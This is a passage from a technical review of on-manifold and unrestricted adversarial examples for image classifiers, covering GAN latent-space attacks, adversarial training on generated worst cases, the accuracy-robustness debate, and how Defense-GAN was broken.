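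Pixel-space attacks are a special case of this. Suppose the "generator" is a numbered list of the test images in each class, and the code is an image's number. If $\lambda_1$ is infinite, the code cannot leave its starting value, so the search can only change the noise. If $\lambda_2$ is also 0, the search is close to projected gradient descent on a test image inside an $\ell_\infty$ ball.

With an actual GAN, the noise moves the image out of the generator's range, so an attack that succeeds with noise is weaker evidence of an on-manifold error than one that succeeds without it.

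### What the search found in 2018

Song and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers from Google Street View) and on CelebA (photographs of celebrities, which the classifiers sorted into male and female). Five paid workers labelled each image and could reject it as unrecognizable. An attack counted as a success if a majority chose the intended class. On real MNIST digits, the majority label matched the official one 99.6% of the time.

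Two of the targets were certified MNIST classifiers, with a proven limit on how often any change of at most 0.1 per pixel can cause an error. The other three had been adversarially trained in pixel space.

| Classifier | Success of small pixel changes | Latent search | Latent search with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, weaker certificate | at most 35.0% | 86.6% | not reported |
| MNIST, stronger certificate | at most 5.8% | 88.8% | not reported |
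| MNIST, adversarially trained | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN, adversarially trained | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA, adversarially trained | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The stronger defence had certificates for 94.2% of the MNIST test images, which leaves the 5.8% in the table. The certificates remain valid, because each one covers only images within 0.1 per pixel of one known image. A new 4 in someone else's handwriting can differ from every known image by much more than 0.1 at many pixels, so no certificate applies to it.

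The 5.8% is the share of test images for which a small change might fool the classifier, while the 88.8% is the share of returned images on which most workers saw the intended digit. Because the attack keeps drawing new codes until it fools the classifier, the 88.8% does not measure how often the classifier fails on realistic digits.

*AT-GAN* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) provides a more direct comparison because it tests the same latent search on networks with and without adversarial training. On one MNIST network, adversarial training with projected gradient descent cut the success rate of projected gradient descent attacks from 100% to 5.9%, but the latent search's rate rose from 82.0% to 84.6%. On another network, the training cut the latent search's rate from 67.7% to 44.5%. These rates seem to count every image that fooled the classifier, without a vote on what the image showed.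 The search took at least two and a half minutes for 1,000 images, compared with 1.8 seconds for projected gradient descent. The paper's own attack retrains the generator instead of searching its latent space.

To test whether the images were realistic, Song and colleagues showed people a generated image next to a real one and asked which was artificial. People picked the right one 76.8% of the time for images that fooled the first certified classifier and 78.2% for the second, where guessing would give 50%. Images from pixel-space attacks with similar success rates were easier to spot, at 92.9% and 87.6%. So the generated digits were more convincing than heavily altered real ones, but people could still usually tell them from real digits. The labels used to calculate the success rates were also somewhat uncertain, since all five workers agreed on only about half of the images.

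Other networks classified most of the images correctly. Song and colleagues took the MNIST images that had fooled the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, kept those whose labels the workers had confirmed, and ran other classifiers on them. A network of the same design but without adversarial training got 95.1% right, compared with 99.5% on ordinary test images. The two certified classifiers did worse, at 77.1% and 84.3%. If the search had mainly found odd digits that any model would misread, the network without adversarial training should have failed far more often. Most of these errors therefore look like faults of the attacked network, which still scored 98.4% on the ordinary test set.

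### Why the digit 1 came out so differently

Against the two certified classifiers, the success rates were 48.3% and 57.3% for the digit 1 and above 80% for every other digit. Every image had already fooled the classifier, so a failure means that most workers didn't see a 1 in the image.

This can happen because the generator draws 1s badly or because the classifier reads them well. Let $q$ be the share of codes for which the generator draws something other than the requested digit, and let $e$ be the share of properly drawn digits that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier never gives the requested label to a badly drawn digit, and the search picks at random among the apparent errors, its success rate is

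$$\frac{e(1-q)}{e(1-q)+q}$$

With $q = 1\%$ and $e = 10\%$, this comes to 91%. If the classifier improves to $e = 1\%$ and the generator stays the same, the figure falls to 50%. If the classifier were perfect, every image the search returned would be a generator mistake. Gradient descent does not pick images at random, but it can also find only errors that exist.

Both explanations are plausible for the digit 1. It is usually a single stroke and people write it in fewer ways than an 8, so the classifiers may have made few genuine errors on it. But a small bend at the top can turn a 1 into a 7, and 7 had the second-lowest success rates, at 80.8% and 81.4%, which suggests that the search sometimes turned one digit into the other. Having workers also label ordinary outputs of the generator, before any search, would have helped to separate the explanations.

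According to their table of settings, Song and colleagues set $\lambda_2$, the weight on the term meant to prevent label changes, to zero in all MNIST runs and used the term only for SVHN and CelebA. Its absence can't explain why 1 did worse than the other digits, since it was missing for all of them, but including it might have prevented some of the failures.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect that when the classifier's answer differs from the intended class, the classifier is usually wrong. The generator turns a short code into an image made of many more numbers, which the classifier takes as input. For random linear functions, a small change to each input number has less effect on a typical output number when there are fewer inputs. A small change to the code should therefore be less likely to change the image's class than to change the classifier's answer. They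 concede that this argument rests on strong assumptions, including that a network behaves locally like a matrix of independent random entries. The prediction failed for the digit 1 and the first certified classifier, where slightly more than half of the images did not show the intended digit.

One way to avoid the problem is to search for objects that belong to none of the classifier's classes. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan, 2020) uses an existing GAN that generates company logos to search for logos that a traffic-sign detector mistakes for signs. Every such detection is an error as long as the GAN never generates an actual traffic sign.

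This also let them drop the requirement to stay near a starting code. They penalised a code only if the mean of its numbers was no longer near 0 or their variance was no longer near 1, as they are in random codes. The search could then move much further without using codes that were rare in the generator's training. They report that printed logos still fooled the detectors when the camera moved.

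### Whose images the generator had seen

Song and colleagues trained the target classifiers only on each dataset's training images, but trained the generator on both the training and test images. For SVHN, they also gave the generator 531,131 extra images, so it learned from about 630,000 photographs, compared with about 73,000 for the classifier. They justify this by assuming that an attacker can get many images.

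Training the generator on more data helps someone who controls the test, because the search may reach kinds of input that the classifier's training set lacks. If the setup is meant to model an attacker, it assumes that the attacker has far more examples than the people who built the classifier. That may be realistic for house numbers, which anyone can photograph, but less so for private data such as medical scans.

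It also makes it harder to distinguish on-manifold robustness from generalization. The adversarially trained MNIST network already misclassified 1.6% of the test images. If the generator had learned to reproduce some of those images, the search could just rediscover errors that an ordinary test had found.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

A generator is only one possible source of unrestricted adversarial examples. In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (September 2018), Brown and Olsson invited attackers in the bird-or-bicycle contest to use any source, including their own photographs, 3D rendering, image editing and generative models.

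Under the rules in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, a defending model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It could abstain on any image an attacker sent, but it had to answer correctly on at least 80% of a hidden set of ordinary images. Attackers could see all of the model's code and parameters.

At least three people would check each attacker's image, and all of them would have to be certain that it was unambiguous. The bird or bicycle had to be real, fully visible and large in the picture. This is much stricter than the majority vote of Song and colleagues, about half of whose images would have failed if all five workers had to agree. Strict judging prevents label changes from counting as successes, but it also excludes some realistic inputs from the search, such as a bird half hidden behind a branch.

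Half of the prize money was for the first defence to survive 90 days, and half was for attackers. Even a winning defence would have shown only that nobody found an error in those 90 days, which depends on how hard people tried.

The organisers first held a warm-up with three fixed attacks, none of which used a generative model. Two were pixel-space attacks, and the third rotated and shifted the images. The organisers demonstrated that a model could pass this stage without being robust. They stopped both pixel-space attacks by adding random noise to each image and rounding the model's output to a yes or no, which removed the information the attacks needed.

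An ordinary network correctly classified only 1.6% of the images from the stronger pixel-space attack. The leaderboard of *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* lists an entry from December 2019 that scored 100% on all three attacks, with abstentions allowed on a fifth of the images. The organisers were checking that entry and preparing to launch the full contest in April 2020, according to the status notice copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. There is no sign that they launched it. As of December 2025, the code repository of *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* showed no changes after 17 September 2020.

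## Training on worst cases from a VAE-GAN: is on-manifold robustness the same as generalization?

Song and colleagues used a generator only to attack classifiers. Stutz and colleagues also trained classifiers on the images such an attack finds, and this often made the classifiers more accurate on ordinary test images. They concluded that on-manifold robustness is essentially the same as generalization. Their experiments show the two are closely related, but later results show that a classifier can generalize well and still fail almost everywhere under an on-manifold search.

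### A separate generator for each class

Let $p$ be the true distribution of images and labels, and let $\tilde x$ be an altered version of an image $x$ with label $y$. Stutz and colleagues call $\tilde x$ an on-manifold adversarial example if

$$f(\tilde x) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad p(y \mid \tilde x) > p(y' \mid \tilde x) \;\text{ for every } y' \neq y$$

Here $p(y \mid \tilde x)$ is the probability that an image identical to $\tilde x$ has the label $y$. If the search distorts a 5 so much that most digits with that shape are 6s, the second condition fails, and a classifier that predicts "6" is not wrong.

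Nobody knows $p$ for handwriting, so Stutz and colleagues enforced the condition indirectly. They trained a separate generator for each class, and a search that starts from a 5 uses only the generator for 5s. This works as long as that generator never produces a different digit.

Each generator is a VAE-GAN, which is a VAE with codes of ten numbers and a GAN's discriminator added. Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, give the decoder's training loss as

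$$\lambda\,\|x - \text{dec}(z)\|_1 - \log \text{dis}(\text{dec}(z))$$

The first term adds up the differences between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. The second is small when the discriminator classifies the rebuilt image as real. Stutz and colleagues tuned the weight $\lambda$ separately for each dataset. On EMNIST they also tuned it for individual digits, using 2.5 for most digits and 5.6 for the digit 1.

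The attack is the local search over $\text{dec}(z+\zeta)$ around an image's code $z$. Each number in the code may change by at most 0.3 and must stay between −2 and 2. The range limit keeps the search among codes that were common in the generator's training, but it also excludes some images the generator could draw. If codes follow a standard bell curve, about 37% of them have at least one of their ten numbers outside the range, so the search misses the images they produce, probably including many of the more unusual ones.

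The latent-space adversarial training objective is

$$\min_w \sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le 0.3} L\big(f(\text{dec}(z_n+\zeta); w),\, y_n\big)$$

where $w$ stands for the classifier's weights and $z_n$ is the code of the $n$-th training image. In practice, half of the images in training were unaltered.

### Letters with a known manifold

To find out how much depends on the generator, Stutz and colleagues built a dataset that needs no learned one. FONTS contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. For each letter and font, they made 112 small images by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letter by up to 90 degrees either way. Six numbers describe such a transformation. Together with the font and the letter they determine the image completely, so the drawing procedure is itself a perfect generator. (The labels are slightly less perfect, since an H on its side looks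 much like an I with serifs.)

Stutz and colleagues ran the same experiments on EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and, with fewer variations, CelebA. They controlled how well the classifiers generalized by training them on 13 amounts of data, from 250 to 40,000 images, with five networks for each combination of amount and training method.

### Do pixel-space attacks leave the manifold?

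Their first claim is that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold almost at a right angle, as measurements on the synthetic letters of FONTS showed. On EMNIST, they approximated the manifold near a test image by a flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours, and found that attacked images were about as far from that space as from the original image.

Stutz and colleagues reason that a well-trained network has a low loss everywhere on the manifold, so a step along the manifold hardly changes the loss. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so if the loss is constant along the manifold, the gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold. This can only be approximately true, because on-manifold adversarial examples would not exist if the loss were low everywhere on the manifold.

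The right angle also doesn't show that pixel-space attacks avoid the manifold, because a completely random step would leave the manifold at almost a right angle too. An EMNIST image has 784 pixels, so only about 50/784, or 6%, of a random step's squared length would lie inside a 50-dimensional space. The measurement shows only that the attacks do not favour the manifold.

Later studies of CIFAR10 disagree about whether classifiers are more vulnerable to changes along the manifold or off it. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) limited a pixel-space attack to the 500 directions in which the training images of a class vary most. Accuracy fell to 12%, compared with 22% when the attack used the 500 directions of least variation. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) instead approximated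 the manifold separately around each image, and found that attacks off the manifold needed much smaller changes than attacks along it. The on-manifold changes visibly added features of the class the network switched to.

These results are easier to reconcile if the manifold has only ten or twenty dimensions per class, as Salvatore and colleagues estimated. Most steps within a 500-dimensional space would then leave the manifold, so Xiao and colleagues would mainly have compared smooth changes with fine-grained ones. The visible changes in the other study raise a different doubt, because an image of a plane that has acquired the features of a bird may no longer show a plane.

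### Where training on worst cases helped

The second claim, that adversarial examples also exist on the manifold, held on all four datasets. But Stutz and colleagues found them much harder to obtain than pixel-space ones. On FONTS, the search moved or turned a letter. On the learned manifolds, it made changes such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Most results on CelebA did not look realistic.

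As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack both fell. This is the main evidence for the third claim, that on-manifold robustness is generalization. The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where Stutz and colleagues think the generated examples were too unlike real errors.

If on-manifold robustness is the same as generalization, training on on-manifold worst cases should reduce ordinary test error. It reduced error substantially on FONTS, especially when there were few training images, and a learned VAE-GAN worked nearly as well as the exact manifold. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the generators approximating these images less well.

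They tested this explanation by doing without a generator. For each real training image, they searched for the shift, shear, scaling and rotation that most increased the loss:

$$\min_w \sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_{\|t\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(T(x_n; t); w),\, y_n\big)$$

Here $T(x; t)$ is the image $x$ after a transformation with the six parameters in $t$. On FONTS, training on the worst-case transformations is the same as training on the exact manifold. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it restored the gain that was lost with the learned generators, and it worked better than applying random transformations of the same kind. So searching for the worst case does help on Fashion-MNIST, provided the images are good enough. A transformed photograph of a shoe keeps all of its detail, whereas a VAE-GAN has to rebuild the shoe from ten numbers. But such a transformation can never turn the shoe into another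 style, which a good generator might do.

The label condition also matters in practice. When Stutz and colleagues trained one VAE-GAN on all classes together, the search turned some digits into others, even after they reduced the limit on the change to each latent coordinate from 0.3 to 0.1. Training a classifier on these images gave slightly worse test accuracy than normal training on both FONTS and EMNIST.

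### Why a correlation is not an identity

Stutz and colleagues argue that an on-manifold adversarial example has non-zero probability under the data distribution, and is therefore simply a generalization error. That is true of each example, but it does not make the two rates equal. Test error is the probability that a random input is wrong:

$$P\big(f(x) \neq y\big)$$

On-manifold vulnerability is the probability that a random input has an error somewhere near it:

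$$P\big(\text{some } \zeta \text{ with } \|\zeta\| \le \eta \text{ gives } f(\text{dec}(z+\zeta)) \neq y\big)$$

A classifier with no errors scores zero on both measures. Otherwise the second, the share of inputs near an error, depends on how the errors are arranged. Suppose the data lie evenly on a line from −1 to 1 and a classifier has a test error of 1%. If the errors form a single stretch of length 0.02, away from the ends and the class boundary, 11% of inputs are within 0.1 of an error. If the errors instead form ten evenly spaced stretches of length 0.002, every input is that close to one.

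On the concentric spheres, a network's error rate nearly determined its on-manifold robustness because the networks' errors lay close to the isoperimetric limit. This relationship is not guaranteed to hold for other data.

The measurements of Stutz and colleagues reflect the difference between on-manifold robustness and generalization. Their success rate counts only images that the classifier originally got right, so it excludes ordinary test errors. They also note that the search on FONTS finds hard images regardless of how likely they are, whereas likely images count for more in the test error. The success rate also depends heavily on the attack. On EMNIST, a search that limited changes to the code to a Euclidean distance of 0.3 succeeded on at most a few per cent of images, while an attack that penalised large changes without capping them succeeded on more than half, against networks with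 similar test errors.

The correlation also appeared where their explanation for it doesn't apply. On CelebA, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often as test error fell, even though most of the images were unrealistic. The same happened with the generator for all classes, whose images often had the wrong label. In these cases the attacks weren't finding errors on plausible inputs, so the correlation must have some other cause. Perhaps more training data makes a network better at many related things.

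A stronger test is to change on-manifold robustness and see whether generalization follows. Xiao and colleagues trained networks normally, on pixel-space attacks and on latent attacks, with a generator that also receives the label. The table shows their accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset and training | Ordinary test images | Pixel-space attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 98.82 | 3.92 | 10.74 |
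| MNIST, pixel-space | 98.73 | 95.51 | 15.53 |
| MNIST, latent-space | 98.63 | 2.11 | 96.78 |
| CIFAR10, normal | 91.80 | 5.39 | 3.41 |
| CIFAR10, pixel-space | 80.72 | 50.18 | 8.51 |
| CIFAR10, latent-space | 78.93 | 3.21 | 26.66 |
| ImageNet, normal | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet, pixel-space | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
| ImageNet, latent-space | 78.10 | 0.03 | 27.53 |

On MNIST, latent-space training raised accuracy under the latent attack from 11% to 97%, while ordinary accuracy fell slightly. This could not happen if on-manifold robustness and generalization were the same thing. One objection is that a learned generator does not produce the true manifold. The latent-trained network scored 99.66% against a weaker, one-step latent attack, higher than its score on real digits, so it may partly have learned how the generator draws each digit.

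In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) avoided this objection by using data whose distribution they knew exactly. In their simplest task, every coordinate of an input lies between −10 and 10 for one class and between 20 and 40 for the other. They attacked only networks with more than 99% test accuracy, using an evolutionary search that tries many variations of an input and continues from the most promising. Unless the training set was very large, the search found a misclassified input of the same class near almost every correctly classified one. In 500 dimensions, even 10 million training points did not prevent this.

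They then took a robust network, trained on 100,000 points in 20 dimensions, and changed one source of randomness at a time. With newly drawn training data, the attack succeeded on 8% of inputs. With new random starting weights, it succeeded on 99%. All of these networks had passed the 99% accuracy threshold, so that level of accuracy says very little about on-manifold robustness. (Their exact error rates below 1% may still have differed, and with them some of the robustness.)

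Madan and colleagues also rendered about half a million images of 3D objects with random camera positions and lighting, and searched for small changes to either that caused an error. Among seven networks, the more accurate ones were generally harder to fool, much as Stutz and colleagues had found. But two versions of the same network had similar test accuracy, 75% and 76%, and failed on 71% and 58% of images respectively when the camera moved. A network with 82% accuracy was harder to fool by moving the camera than one with 80%, but easier to fool by changing the light. On average, the successful camera changes were only 1% to 2% of the possible range. The search also found errors in new views of ImageNet photographs. Another model generated those views, and Madan and colleagues left out the blurry ones but could not be sure the rest were realistic.

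### Training on natural images

Madan and colleagues also tried training on the errors they had found. In 100 dimensions, they added 20,000 of them to 100,000 ordinary training points and retrained the network, but the attack still succeeded every time. They explain that adding the errors does little more than make the training set slightly larger. Unlike Stutz and colleagues, they did not search for new errors at every training step, so the result is weak evidence against latent-space adversarial training.

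The CIFAR10 result of Xiao and colleagues is more direct evidence. Latent-space training lowered ordinary accuracy by 13 percentage points, and the network classified only 27% of images correctly against the attack used in training. On ImageNet, in a setting taken from work with StyleGAN, a large GAN, ordinary accuracy rose by more than three points. Generator quality could plausibly explain the difference, as Stutz and colleagues would predict, but Xiao and colleagues did not compare generators on the same dataset.

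Tran, Ngole Mboula and Starck (2020), in *Manifold Attack*, replaced the generator with mixtures of real training images. In the version they used for classification, a new input is a weighted average of two images, and its label is the same average of their labels:

$$\tilde x = \gamma x_i + (1-\gamma)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \gamma y_i + (1-\gamma)y_j$$

The existing method Mix-up picks the weight $\gamma$ at random, whereas Tran and colleagues adjust it to increase the loss. An even mixture of two photographs looks like a double exposure and is certainly off the manifold, so they start with most of the weight on one image and take only a small step.

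On a subset of ImageNet, test error was 33.8% with normal training, 32.1% with Mix-up and 31.8% with its adversarial version. Cut-Mix, which also combines images, had a lower error of 30.9% without searching for worst cases. The gain from searching for worst cases was larger when only 250 training images had labels. Adding the search to an existing method reduced the average error from 12.7% to 10.6% on CIFAR10 and from 7.0% to 5.5% on SVHN, with an improvement in all four runs on each dataset.

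Tran and colleagues also report that the ImageNet networks became more robust to pixel-space attacks, but they tested this only with one-step attacks computed on a different network. Stutz and colleagues found that such transferred attacks can succeed on 10% of images or fewer when direct attacks succeed on 80%, so the gain might have been much smaller under a direct attack.

Latent-space training gave a much larger benefit in detecting AI-generated images, a task where generated images are part of the real data. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) trained a detector on examples found by changing a diffusion model's starting noise. Average accuracy on GenImage, a benchmark with images from several generators, rose from 79.2% to 94.6%. Training on pixel-space attacks helped much less. The diffusion model's images belong to the "generated"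 class however unrealistic they look, so the usual worry about an imperfect generator hardly applies.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

The fourth claim of Stutz and colleagues is that better generalization does not make a given network less robust to pixel-space attacks. When they increased the amount of training data and changed nothing else, test error fell but the attacks' success rate barely moved, except for networks with pixel-space adversarial training. The simple fully connected networks were a weak test of this claim, because attacks on them succeeded close to 100% of the time at every training size, so their robustness could hardly have become worse.

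The claim was a reply to *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which proved that on some data no classifier can be both accurate and robust. In the paper's example, the label $y$ is 1 or −1. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p = 0.95$, and $d$ weak features are each drawn from a bell curve with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all $d$ weak features has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt d$. If $\eta = 3/\sqrt d$, a classifier that uses this average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by $2\eta$ can move all the weak means from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, which makes the same classifier almost always wrong. With 10,000 weak features, the attacker needs to change each one by only 0.06.

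No other classifier escapes the problem. If its ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then its accuracy under attack is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

At 99% ordinary accuracy this comes to 19%. This is because an attacked positive input with a correct strong feature looks just like an ordinary negative input with a wrong one. An accurate classifier must classify the ordinary input as negative, so it also classifies the attacked one as negative. A classifier that relies only on the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

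Stutz and colleagues reply that the attack changes the true label. In their worked example the strong feature was already misleading, but the argument also holds when the strong feature is correct, as it usually is. A correct strong feature favours the original label by $\log 19 \approx 2.9$ in log-odds, while after the attack the weak features favour the other label by 18 on average. Under their definition, a classifier that then gives the other label is right.

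But this definition decides the answer in advance, because under it a classifier that always chooses the most probable label has no adversarial examples on any dataset. Tsipras and colleagues instead keep the label that the input had before the attack, and they acknowledge that this ideal classifier is therefore not robust on their data. The two groups agree on the mathematics but disagree about which label an altered input should have.

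For photographs, Tsipras and colleagues' answer seems more natural. If thousands of invisible changes give a picture of a cat the pixel statistics of a dog, people still see a cat. The most probable label is also undefined for an image with zero probability under the data distribution. Stutz and colleagues' first claim implies that pixel-space attacks mostly produce such images. They acknowledge that their definition needs inputs with non-zero probability and that other definitions may lead to other conclusions.

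Stutz and colleagues also disputed *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which compared 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust. They objected that these models differ in design and training, whereas their own claim is about training one design on more or less data. Both findings can be true, because more data may leave a network's robustness unchanged even if the most accurate designs are less robust.

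The effect of pixel-space adversarial training on accuracy is easier to measure. Stutz and colleagues found that on FONTS, this training needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normal training. They suggest that the network has to learn the attack's noise patterns as well as the letters. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many.

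Xiao and colleagues describe a mechanism that fits the idea of extra patterns to learn. They model the data as a Gaussian cloud with variance $\lambda_i$ along its $i$-th main direction, and calculate which cloud a model learns from attacked data. If the attack may use any direction, the learned variance exceeds the true one by the factor

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{L\lambda_i} + \sqrt{\frac14 + \frac{1}{L\lambda_i}}$$

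where $L$ is now the attacker's penalty for large changes. With $L = 1$, the factor is about 1.2 for a variance of 10 and about 14 for a variance of 0.1. Pixel-space training therefore mostly adapts the model to directions in which real data hardly vary. If the data lie exactly on a flat manifold, latent-space training increases the variance by the same factor in every direction along it and leaves the other directions alone. This would explain why neither kind of training in the table protected much against the other kind of attack. Training on both at once worked on MNIST, where accuracy was about 96% under each attack and 98.45% on ordinary images.

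## Defense-GAN and the search through its own generator

A generator can also protect a classifier that has already finished training, by cleaning each input before the classifier receives it. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a GAN on a classifier's training images. For each new input $x$, their defence looks for the code whose image is closest to it:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

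The classifier then labels $G(z^*)$, the projection of $x$ onto the generator's range, instead of $x$ itself. No formula gives $z^*$, so in the main experiments the defence started from ten random codes, took 200 gradient steps from each and kept the image closest to $x$.

### Why projection looked safe

Projection works perfectly on the line from the first section. The classifier $\text{sign}(x_1 + 10x_2)$ gets (1, −0.11) wrong, but projection moves that point to (1, 0), the closest point on the line, which the classifier gets right. Attacks that rely on $x_2$ therefore fail, however large the weight on it.

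Samangouei and colleagues expected much the same for images, because a GAN trained only on clean images should be unable to reproduce an attacker's noise. Under ideal training it would also reproduce every real image almost exactly, so cleaning would not reduce accuracy. The defence can be built without knowing the attack, and an attacker who wants gradients has to trace each pixel's effect through all 200 steps of the search.

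In the Defense-GAN tests, the one-step attack with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel cut one MNIST network's accuracy from 99.7% to 21.7%. The defence raised accuracy under attack to 98.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, the same network design had 93.4% accuracy without an attack, 10.2% under attack and 87.9% under attack with the defence. These were white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows every detail of the classifier and the defence.

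They also tried a black-box attack, in which the attacker sees only the classifier's answers, trains a substitute network on them and computes the changes on that substitute. Against the same defended networks, with changes of the same size, this attack reduced accuracy to 91–93% on MNIST and 48–59% on Fashion-MNIST. It lowered accuracy more than the white-box attack did. Extra knowledge cannot make an attacker weaker, so the white-box attack must have missed changes that would have worked.

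Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list this pattern among the signs that a defence merely hides the gradients an attack needs. They examined nine defences accepted at one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They completely broke six of those seven, all except Defense-GAN.

### An attack that only a perfect projection would let through

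Athalye and colleagues first avoided the projection. They started from the generated digit closest to a test image and changed its code until the classifier misclassified the result, while keeping the result near the test image. They always succeeded, and the average change had a Euclidean length of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an attack on the undefended classifier. A perfect projection would return such an image unchanged, because it is already in the generator's range.

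The attack failed against the actual defence because gradient descent rarely finds the exact code for the adversarial digit. Defense-GAN therefore replaced the digit with a slightly different one, which the classifier often labelled correctly.

Their second attack ran the real projection but computed gradients as if the projection left the image unchanged, a trick they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack reduced accuracy to 55% with changes of up to about 4.0 in length, and they did not get it any lower.

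### Two nearby images that the classifier labels differently

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, a paper that first appeared in 2017, closed this gap. They started from a stricter version of the defence that rejects any input further than $r$ from the closest generated image it finds. Suppose it accepts both a real image $x$ and an altered version $x'$ at most $\varepsilon$ away, and replaces them with $G(z)$ and $G(z')$. The route from $G(z)$ to $x$, on to $x'$ and then to $G(z')$ has a length of at most $r + \varepsilon + r$. The worst that an attacker can do is therefore no worse than the solution to

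$$\max_{z,\,z'} L\big(f(G(z)),\, f(G(z'))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G(z) - G(z')\|_2 \le 2r + \varepsilon$$

where $L$ measures how much the classifier's two answers disagree.

Projection cannot remove such a pair, because each image is its own closest match in the generator's range. The classifier therefore receives both images unchanged and classifies them differently. The rejection rule doesn't catch them either, because both are at distance zero from the range. The bound also covers inexact projection, since it allows for any codes the defence might return whose images lie within $r$ of the inputs.

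On the line, the shifted classifier $\text{sign}(x_1 - 0.2 + 10x_2)$ labels (0.19, 0) and (0.21, 0) differently, although both belong to the positive class. But a perfect classifier also labels two nearby points differently, (−0.01, 0) and (0.01, 0), so a changed label isn't always an error. The same is true in the search of Zhao and colleagues. On CelebA, many of the pairs Jalal and colleagues found had both male and female features, and some differed in details such as facial hair.

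To break Defense-GAN, they had to start from a given test image with a known label $y$, so they searched for a single code:

$$\max_{z}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\, L\!\left(f\!\left(G(z) + \sigma\frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\right),\, y\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G(z) - x\|_2 \le 4.0$$

Here $\tau$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its length. At each step, the attack averages the loss over 100 noisy copies of the generated image. This favours images whose close neighbours the classifier also gets wrong, so the attack still works when the projection returns a slightly different image.

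With the defence settings Athalye and colleagues had used, accuracy fell to 3%, compared with 55% under their attack. The original settings use far fewer gradient steps, so the reconstructions vary more from run to run. Jalal and colleagues compensated by trying larger values of $\sigma$ for each image, and accuracy fell to 5%. This answered the challenge Athalye and colleagues had left open.

A change of length 4.0 is large for a small digit, and Jalal and colleagues report no human labels for the altered images, so some may show a different digit. This seems unlikely to explain most of the collapse, because the first attack by Athalye and colleagues had already found errors in the generator's range at about half that distance. The generator had removed off-manifold noise, but the classifier still misclassified some images the generator could produce.

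### Training on the pairs

Jalal and colleagues then used the paired search for training:

$$\min_\theta\; \mu \max_{z,\,z'} L\big(f_\theta(G(z)), f_\theta(G(z'))\big) + (1-\mu)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

The first term penalises disagreement within nearby pairs, now up to $2r + 2\varepsilon$ apart, and the second is the ordinary training loss. The weight $\mu$ balances the two.

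They argue that a classifier without such pairs has no adversarial examples near real images, provided the generator comes close to every real image. This is true if the classifier projects its inputs first. Without projection, the claim fails on the line, where $\text{sign}(x_1 + 10x_2)$ has no faulty pairs but still gets (1, −0.11) wrong. The distance between two inputs limits how far apart their projections can be, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier gives an input and its projection the same label.

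In practice, they continued to use pixel-space adversarial training. They started with an MNIST network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, searched a VAE's range for 50 pairs, and took one small gradient step to reduce the disagreement. Then they ran five more passes of pixel-space training over the data. They repeated the search, step, and training for about ten rounds. The results below were measured on the original test images, without projection. The attack was 40-step projected gradient descent.

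| Training method | Accuracy, $\ell_2$ change up to 1.5 | Accuracy, $\ell_2$ change up to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-space adversarial training | 89.93% | 76.09% |
| TRADES, a variant of it | 91.88% | 69.59% |
| Pixel-space training with pairs | 96.26% | 95.21% |

The best earlier result at 1.5 was 91.88%, and the pairs raised it to 96.26%. Jalal and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Pixel-space training alone eventually reached 100% accuracy under attack on the training images but stayed near 90% on the test images. The pairs don't start from any training image, so they expose errors that the network no longer makes on the training images.

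The last column of the table is harder to believe. All three networks were trained against changes of up to 1.5. When the limit rose to 2.5, the first two lost 14 and 22 points, but the third lost only one. Athalye and colleagues consider a much larger limit barely helping the attacker to be another sign of hidden gradients. The network may be that robust, but the table includes only attacks by projected gradient descent, and increasing them to 100 steps changed every figure by less than a point. An attack that needs no gradients would have been a better check.

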